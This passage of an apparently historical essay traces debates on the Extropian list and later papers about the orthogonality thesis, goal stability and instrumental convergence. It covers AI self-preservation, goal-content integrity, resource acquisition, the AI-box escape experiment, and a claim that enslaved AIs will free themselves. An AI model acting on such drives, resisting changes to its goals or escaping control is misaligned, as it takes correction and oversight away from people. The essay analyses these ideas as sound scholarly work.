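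The factual reply explains many conversions well. Someone who leaves a church after deciding that God doesn't exist may care about kindness and truth as much as before. A person who joins a church may always have wanted to obey whatever deserves obedience, and now believes they have found it. Their behaviour changes completely because they have a new belief about the world.

The test of torment is weaker. People who confess under torture may value their faith very highly but be unable to bear the pain. Some converts have died for the religion they adopted as adults, so for them at least it was more than an official policy.

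Bostrom's replies make his claim hard to refute. When a value changes for a reason, he can say either that it wasn't fundamental or that the change wasn't rational. Yudkowsky saw this and asked whether fundamental values were just "whatever values don't change". Bostrom said not exactly, and pointed to RatioBot, whose list of values anyone can check. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what his own fundamental values were and had discovered them gradually. For people, his claim is closer to a definition than to a finding. It is more useful for machines, if somebody can build one with a list of values to inspect.

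Yudkowsky said that a purpose can rationally change when its justification fails, but a justification normally depends on something else that the person wants. If I stop giving to a charity because I learn that it wastes the money, I still want to help the people it was meant for. The chain of justifications must end either in something the person wants for its own sake or in nothing.

### Is "do what is right" an empty goal?

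Yudkowsky thought they led to "do what is right". He thought an AI would not face logical pressure to change that value for a long time, and that anything more specific wasn't fundamental. Bostrom replied that this came close to telling someone to do whatever is best, which he called "entirely vacuous".

Yudkowsky defended the phrase by describing its effect on him. He wouldn't try to bring about the Singularity if he thought it was wrong, so doing right took priority over it, and he would drop one goal for another that was more likely to be right. This shows that the phrase can affect someone who already has moral opinions. Two people who both want to do right will still act in opposite ways if one thinks eating meat is murder and the other doesn't.

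Bostrom's charge that it is vacuous to tell a machine to do what is "right" is too strong if moral truth exists and the machine can find it. The instruction would then have content, even though it doesn't reveal in advance what the machine will do. If there is no moral truth, the charge is correct. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know which was the case. A programmer would also have to tell the machine where to look for moral truth, and the word "right" doesn't do that.

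He also named one value that an AI would keep for a long time, and so conceded to Bostrom that a mind can have a lasting final goal. After that, they disagreed only about which goals could last.

### How principles turn into behaviour

Brown raised a problem that remains even if a machine never changes its principles. In an example that Bostrom quoted, a machine starts from "harming humans is wrong" and extends this to sentient life, then to living things, until it concludes that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If it also believes force is permissible to prevent murder, it may blow up a McDonald's to save the cows.

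Bostrom thought builders could easily avoid this by giving the machine a desire to interpret its values as they had intended. That would rule out bombing the restaurant, since nobody who forbids harm to humans intends that. Brown answered that stated principles don't uniquely determine what anyone will do. People who share a philosophy quarrel bitterly about what it requires, and a machine more intelligent than its makers will see implications they never thought of. In those cases the makers had no intention for it to follow, or had several that conflicted.

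Brown expected machines to revise even their fundamental values occasionally, as people do when they find conflicts among them or meet new situations. He guessed that major changes might take minds of human ability thousands of years. Posthuman minds would live hundreds or thousands of times faster, so a change that took 2,000 years at human speed might take them two years. Bostrom replied that much of what Brown described was only a change in how a mind applies its values or makes decisions.

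This distinction matters in philosophy, but it makes little difference to the restaurant's customers. If growing intelligence can lead a machine from a harmless interpretation of a principle to a deadly one, people are in danger even though the principle hasn't changed.

Brown thought that machines wouldn't suddenly "decide to be psychotic". They would arrive at views that people might share if they had the same intelligence and experience, and he asked whether anyone had a right to expect more. Bostrom answered "emphatically NO" if selection produced selfish machines that wiped people out and took their resources. This was a slightly different case from Brown's, which involved machines that reason from human values rather than machines shaped by competition. Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to build an AI that wanted to compete with its own children. Bostrom suspected that many people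 would, and that such a mind could evolve even if nobody built one.

### Needed, stable and independent goals

These arguments mix three claims: that a mind needs goals, that its basic goals are stable, and that they are independent of how intelligent it is. Each can be true without the others. People have goals that change at puberty, so needing goals doesn't make those goals stable. If all sufficiently intelligent minds reached the same moral truth and kept to it, their goals would be stable but would depend on their intelligence. And if de Garis was right about random self-modification, a machine of any intelligence might have almost any goal, but that goal might soon change.

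| Writer | Does a mind need goals? | Are its basic goals stable? | Are they independent of intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | Assumes so | Mostly, though constitutions slowly evolve | Assumes so in his designs |
| Clemmensen, 1998 | Unsure that the idea of a motive applies | Not necessarily, since the mind controls them | No, motives grow more complex |
| Hanson, 1998 | Not discussed | Selection changes them over time | Largely, with two exceptions |
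| Bostrom, 1999 | Yes, by definition | Yes, unless something non-rational changes them | Implied by his account of rationality |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Not at the start | No, except perhaps "do what is right" | No, choices change with intelligence |
| Brown, 1999 | Assumes so | No, minds gradually revise them | No, greater intelligence speeds up the revision |

The independence of goals from intelligence got the least argument of the three. Bostrom came nearest to arguing for it on 25 February, when he defined a rational agent as one that maximises her expected utility, with her present preferences determining what has utility. He concluded that someone who most wants to spend her life playing the computer game *Duke Nukem* is rational to do so, provided she has considered the long-term effects, though he allowed that it might not be noble. The definition doesn't limit what an agent may prefer,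 so a very intelligent agent could apparently prefer anything.

But being rational in this sense isn't the same as being intelligent, and a definition can't show that minds with strange preferences will actually exist. Bostrom had also seemed to allow for the opposite view the day before. He proposed giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and told Yudkowsky that this should be acceptable to him because, if there was an objective morality, the superintelligences "should discover that" and change their values accordingly. Bostrom may only have been arguing from Yudkowsky's assumptions, but taken at face value, his reply implies that a superintelligence's goals depend on what it is intelligent enough to discover.

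On 3 March, Yudkowsky asked Bostrom what he would do if a superintelligent Power told him that all Powers shared all his values except "blissful". Bostrom answered that he might conclude he had misdescribed what he had in mind. That answer treats the Power as an expert on what Bostrom already wanted, which is consistent with his theory. It doesn't explain why all the Powers would agree. If minds that began with different goals converged like that, it would be strong evidence that intelligence influences goals.

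Yudkowsky was sure that AIs would replace whatever goals people gave them, "no matter what we do to prevent it". Bostrom replied on 4 March that others, such as Moravec, disagreed, and that he thought the question was open.

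## How much of the orthogonality thesis did these writers anticipate, and did they influence it?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Before 2000 Hanson and Bostrom came closest to it, and Moravec gave his imagined robots goals that their reasoning could not change. Vinge and de Garis doubted that superintelligence would be benevolent, which is a much weaker claim. Bostrom later cited Vinge and Moravec on how suddenly and how soon superintelligence might arrive, but he credited neither of them with the thesis.

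### What the thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asked readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. With a few exceptions, every point on the graph represents a possible agent. In his deliberately silly examples, an AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate decimal places of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought an AI with a goal like these would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

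Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on this narrow definition. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain, except pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

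The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limited the thesis to which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. People might know how to build a superintelligence and still find it very hard to give it the goal they chose.

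The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no motivation to act on them. Bostrom didn't want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he described three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. In December 1998 he had told Yudkowsky only that knowing the good and acting on it were different questions.

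### Every, some and almost any

The orthogonality thesis is broader than the claim that intelligence doesn't make a mind good, though the two are easily confused. That claim requires only that some intelligent minds could fail to be good, while the thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.

| Claim | Possible minds it concerns | What would refute it |
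|---|---|---|
| Every superintelligence would be benevolent | All of them | One possible superintelligence that is not benevolent |
| Some superintelligence would not be benevolent | At least one | A proof that all of them must be |
| Almost any intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Nearly every pairing | A large class of goals that no superintelligence could have |

Suppose there are 1,000 final goals, 30 of them benevolent. Someone who expects benevolence thinks a superintelligence could have only those 30. Disagreeing only requires thinking it could have at least one of the other 970, while accepting the orthogonality thesis means thinking it could have nearly any of the 1,000.

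Orthogonality implies that some possible superintelligences would not be benevolent. If nearly every goal is possible, then counting sand is possible, and a machine that wants only to count sand isn't benevolent. But someone can reject the expectation of benevolence without accepting orthogonality. They might believe, for example, that all superintelligences end up either saintly or selfish.

A writer can also doubt that superintelligence would be benevolent without making either of the other claims. De Garis wrote that humans could never be sure of the machines' attitudes, which could be true even if all the machines turned out to be kind.

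Caplan's response to Yudkowsky shows how easily these claims are confused. Yudkowsky asked him which of several statements he denied, starting with a group labelled the orthogonality thesis. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the other statements too full of jargon to judge, but assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. They don't, and he could consistently have accepted the one about niceness and rejected the rest.

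None of these claims gives a probability. Even if orthogonality is true, every superintelligence that people build might still be kind because its builders did their work well.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and it is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient, for example, could have become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated to use, because a machine that needs twenty years to check what its goal is would get little done. Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, therefore defended a restricted version of the thesis, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal apart from those two kinds.

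He started with agents that exist only in theory. Any goal whose success can be measured can serve as a reward signal, and mathematicians have defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that collects about as much reward as any agent could, whatever the signal is. No computer can run AIXI, but such an agent could in theory be given a goal G and asked to design a real machine that would pursue G. If it can do this, then a highly intelligent machine with goal G is possible. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that the agent must fail, and that a human society would also fail, even with a million years and ample funding.

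This argument is hard to answer, though not quite conclusive. Because AIXI's definition fixes what it does, a critic can't argue that it would correct its goal, but can still object that maximising a signal is not what anyone meant by intelligence.

Armstrong next considered machines of roughly human ability. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thought people could probably build an AI with any goal that some human has had. To extend this to other goals, he pointed out that someone with a gun to their head will work hard and cleverly at whatever the gunman wants, though the threat hasn't changed their intelligence. One program could combine a planner that values its own survival with a much simpler routine that measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the planner. The program as a whole would then pursue G.

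Armstrong distinguished two views that oppose the orthogonality thesis for superhuman machines. "Convergence" holds that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" holds that there are large categories of goals they could not have. Armstrong thought convergence very unlikely, because designers who wanted a machine to have a particular goal would use every method they had to stop it from drifting away from that goal. He admitted that this argument works less well against incompleteness, which would be enough to refute the thesis if true.

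His best argument uses an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions about what would happen if people took various actions. Suppose it is connected to a human-level machine with goal G. The machine asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. Together they act as a superintelligence with goal G, though neither is one alone. To reject this argument, a critic has to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would refuse to help a machine whose goal is, say, counting grains of sand. Either claim requires the ability to predict consequences to come with particular goals, and it's hard to see why it would.

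Armstrong thought he had made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but had not proved it. According to a note on an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, the aim was to force people to argue for the idea that a very smart AI would "figure out the right morality", instead of assuming it. He argued for far more than that aim required, since it would have been enough to show that one superintelligence with bad goals was possible.

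### Why a harmless goal may not be safe

A strange goal, such as only calculating pi, does not by itself explain why a machine would be dangerous. The explanation also needs what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them.

Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He described "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves, that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he listed four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

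Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. His own list was staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The pi machine has a reason to do all five. It will calculate more digits if it still exists next year, still has that goal and has more computers.

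A modest goal may not help. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it checks. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the benefit never reaches zero. If the machine has nothing else to do and checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about, it will keep checking and gathering resources for more checks.

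Bostrom thought the reasons to acquire resources were strongest for a superintelligence that has no rivals and has technology that makes resources easy to collect. An agent with powerful competitors, or one that arrives after others have claimed everything, may do better by acquiring less. He also thought some agents have reasons to change their final goals, for instance to convince others that they will keep a bargain.

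People might then be harmed even if no one wished them harm. In the statements that Caplan discussed, Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you" but could use your atoms. The idea of harm through indifference doesn't depend on orthogonality, since builders who pour concrete over an anthill have ordinary human goals.

### Objections to the thesis

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, and they may expect a superintelligence to notice this. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a generally intelligent machine would reason well about everything, including morality, and so would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and suffering is bad. According to the paper, expecting the machine to reason well only about how to achieve its goals would be as arbitrary as expecting it to reason well about everything except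 black holes. The paper also argues that humans evolved to reproduce, yet can reason generally enough to work out morality.

The black-hole comparison is a good one, and Bostrom's own writings make it harder to answer. In his 2012 paper, he allowed that some moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understood them, but replied that a machine could be superb at means-end reasoning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Yet in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he had kept general wisdom in his definition of a superintelligence and had written that it could do ethics better than people to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Such a machine would presumably have the faculty. So if full moral understanding always motivates, the 2012 reply defends the orthogonality thesis for very powerful planners but not for superintelligence as he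 defined it in 2003.

The weak point in the objection is the step from realising to pursuing, which Bostrom had already questioned in 1998. The evolutionary parallel doesn't justify that step, because evolution also gave humans sympathy, which human moral reasoning has been able to draw on from the start. The parallel does suggest that a process which selects for one thing can produce minds that want another, which isn't reassuring about machines.

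A related objection is that arguments for danger use "intelligence" in two senses. The thesis is plausible if intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. But a machine that could outwit all of humanity would need general intelligence, which in people includes asking whether a goal is worth having, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to reconsider its goal. However, skill at achieving goals includes engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that seems dangerous enough. A machine that did reconsider its goal would also need some standard for judging it, as Bostrom told Brown in 1999, and the standard it has is the goal itself.

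In January 2026 some of the old Extropians debated Yudkowsky online. An openly partisan account in Mindplex describes a proposal that, instead of trying to give machines the right goals, people should build peaceful coexistence with AIs through trade and mutual concessions, because AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves. Like Vinge's prisoner analogy, this assumes that the machine wants to be free. Bostrom, however, had written in 2003 that there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity and which had no wish to "liberate" itself.

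Trade is a better safeguard than that assumption, because a machine with almost any goal might trade. But it will trade only while people have something it can't get more easily by other means. Bostrom warned in 2012 that all good behaviour that merely serves some further goal has this weakness. The pi machine would stop cooperating if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

Yudkowsky's present argument relies less on which goals are possible. He says today's language models are black boxes, so nobody can inspect how they work or why they act as they do. The article replies that people are black boxes to one another too, and that some misalignment between sentient beings is normal and even drives progress. People do manage with this, but they have a great deal in common. Bostrom's example was the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities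 seem very different but whose brains were nearly identical. We guess at other people's motives partly by consulting our own, which may not work with a machine.

The thesis can't settle that disagreement, because whether a team's methods produce the goals it intends is an engineering question. Armstrong said the thesis was relevant to AI designers mainly as a warning, since an actual team will use particular methods to aim at a narrow range of goals.

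### How close each writer came

The table compares what the five had written before 2000 with the thesis and the two ideas that usually go with it.

| Writer | Can almost any intelligence have almost any goal? | Do most goals give reasons to seek power and resources? | Can harm come without malice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | No general claim, though he imagined a superhuman "willing slave" | Not argued; his prisoner simply wants to get out | Yes, larger minds may use human-level minds as parts |
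| Moravec | Yes for his robot designs, with no claim about all minds | Partly; competition makes machines take over matter | Yes, machines absorb Earth as they expand |
| De Garis | Partly; attitudes might change in any direction | Partly; shortages set machines against people | Yes, artilects may kill people to save materials |
| Hanson | Nearly; intelligence hardly changes purposes | Partly; selection favours minds that spread | Not discussed in his July 1998 posts |
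| Bostrom | Nearly; his definition of rationality allows any preference | Partly; a mind has reason to keep its values | Partly; selfish machines may take people's resources |

All but Hanson had some version of the idea that a superintelligence could do harm without malice, usually expressed through a comparison with animals. This is the least demanding of the three ideas.

Hanson's remark to Clemmensen is closer to the thesis than it first appears. He said that a mind's purposes don't change much as it grows more intelligent. People can already write simple programs with almost any goal. If you could raise the intelligence of one of those programs step by step without changing its goal, you would end with a superintelligence that had that goal. Hanson didn't draw this conclusion, and he allowed two ways in which intelligence could affect motives, so I would say only that he nearly anticipated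 the thesis.

Moravec's planner, which takes its goals from simpler modules, is the kind of AI design that Armstrong meant when he wrote that some have orthogonality built into them. The thesis is trivially true of such a machine, because its builder can change the goals without changing the planner. Moravec saw that this could produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals, but he didn't ask whether the thesis also held for other kinds of mind.

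It is less clear whether de Garis anticipated the thesis. If random changes can alter a machine's "moral circuits" in any way, a very intelligent machine could have almost any attitude, which is roughly what the thesis requires. But he expected selection for survival to determine which attitudes lasted, as Moravec and Hanson did in their own ways.

This belief in selection is compatible with orthogonality, even though it predicts that most minds will want similar things. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a mind could have, and selection only limits which of those goals become common. Similarly, a shop could give everything away, but few shops that did so would stay in business for long.

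Hanson's selection argument also explains the search for power differently from Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. Hanson's requires a population and many rounds of copying. In Bostrom's, a single machine with no rivals or ancestors would seek resources because they help it achieve its goal. Clemmensen's objection that selection can't predict what the first superintelligence will do was a good one against Hanson, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's or Bostrom's argument.

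Of the people on the list, Doug Bailey came closest to that later argument before 2000. He imagined a machine that took over extra computers simply because it needed them to solve its problem. Novelists had written about similar ideas earlier. In *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), Thomas J. Ryan described a program that learns to protect itself and collect resources.

### Whom Bostrom cited

Similar ideas don't prove influence, and the best written evidence of it is what the later authors cited. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains most of the thesis. He wrote that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. He gave no source for that passage.

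Bostrom did cite these writers elsewhere in the paper. He cited Moravec's *Robot*, along with his own work and Ray Kurzweil's, for the view that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades as hardware improves. He cited Vinge's essay and Hanson's 1998 collection for the possibility that it could arrive suddenly. For the argument about confinement, which Vinge had made ten years earlier, he instead cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which a person playing the machine tries to talk a human guard into releasing it.

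Bostrom did not cite Vinge, Moravec, de Garis or Hanson in his 2012 paper. He credited Omohundro with the idea of convergent goals and Yudkowsky with a point about the human habit of imagining other minds as human. His one source from the Extropian movement was a 1997 article by Alexander Chislenko, which he cited for the idea that software minds able to swap memories and skills might form a "functional soup" instead of separate persons. Vinge had described something very similar in 1993. Bostrom brought the thesis to a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter with the same title as the paper.

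A missing citation doesn't prove much, however. In the 2003 paper Bostrom also wrote that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make", which is almost word for word Good's conclusion, yet Good isn't in the references. Vinge, who had called an obedient superhuman machine a "willing slave", may have influenced the paper too. Bostrom wrote that humans are "rarely willing slaves" but that a superintelligence could be content to serve, and his references include Vinge's essay. But the phrase is fairly common, so he may not have had Vinge in mind.

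The one small piece of direct evidence for Moravec's influence is that Bostrom mentioned him to Yudkowsky in March 1999, while working out his own view. Bostrom knew that Moravec expected built-in goals to last and thought this worth mentioning, but that doesn't show he learned the view from Moravec.

Bostrom's own part in that argument is the clearest precursor of the thesis. In 1999 he held that a mind won't rationally change its fundamental values, except in a case he called a "mind-scan". In 2003 he argued that a true friend doesn't want to become someone who would hurt you, and that a superintelligence with a clearly defined top goal would protect that goal for the same reason. By 2012 he was calling this idea "goal-content integrity" and listing four exceptions to it, the first of which was the mind-scan case, renamed social signalling.

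Hanson may also have contributed. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom listed three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives: from its designers' intentions, from the human mind it was copied from, or from convergent reasons. The second is a special case of what Hanson had called "legacy" in July 1998. Bostrom was active on the list that summer, but the paper doesn't link the idea to Hanson's posts.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

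Yudkowsky became one of the best-known defenders of the thesis, but he originally held the opposite view. He described the change in a series of essays in September 2008.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky revisited his old argument that the possibility of a meaningless life cancels out when deciding what to do. He now thought he had treated value as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain. He had also assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any mind would be what people mean by "right".

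Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he realised some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky didn't think he was wrong, but he wanted a fallback in case superintelligences get no motives from pure logic. That meant working out how to write a morality into a machine, which he had never seriously tried to do.

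The result was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which treats benevolence as something to design. Yudkowsky writes in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he still regarded this as a contingency plan. Having a fallback let him admit a 10%, then a 20%, chance that he had been mistaken without giving up his wish to start building quickly.

Yudkowsky abandoned his old view in late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he credits a science fiction story he never finished, in which a physical effect made certain outcomes happen without any thinking. He already had two examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. With this third example, he saw that all three were what he called optimisation processes, each of which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". A mind of this kind connects possible actions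 to their outcomes and ranks the outcomes. With a different ranking, it will pursue different outcomes just as effectively.

He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He didn't spell out why, but the reason is probably the unknown goal G. A machine built to act as if some valuable goal exists, without that goal being specified, will collect whatever would help with nearly any goal. If there is no such goal to find, it never stops collecting. So a machine with no final goal could take as many resources as the paperclip maker.

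In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky adds that until then he had believed, without quite saying so, that the resulting AI would be too smart to go wrong. He does not credit Vinge, Moravec, de Garis, Hanson or Bostrom with changing his mind in any of these essays. He names only one person who pressed him on the design of minds, Emil Gilliam, who asked whether his plans for AI stuck too closely to the human model.

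Vinge had certainly influenced Yudkowsky earlier. In September 1998, Yudkowsky opened *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* with a passage from Vinge about the inescapable consequences of "unbridled optimism", and concluded from it that a good philosophy should contradict your wishes. He still trusted the ethics of superintelligences for years afterwards. Evidently, someone could know Vinge's work well, admire it and still believe that intelligence would lead to goodness.

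Yudkowsky's silence about Bostrom is more surprising. Bostrom had challenged him on exactly this point in December 1998, and Fabulich's objection a few weeks later was close to the doubt that Yudkowsky dates to 2000. Those exchanges may have had no effect on him, or the effect may have taken two years. Yudkowsky is not a reliable witness on this, as he admits. He couldn't bear to reread his old writing, wasn't sure what order things happened in, and had already accepted one correction from people who were there. The origin of the paperclips is also uncertain. In the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the list, each said he might have thought of them first.
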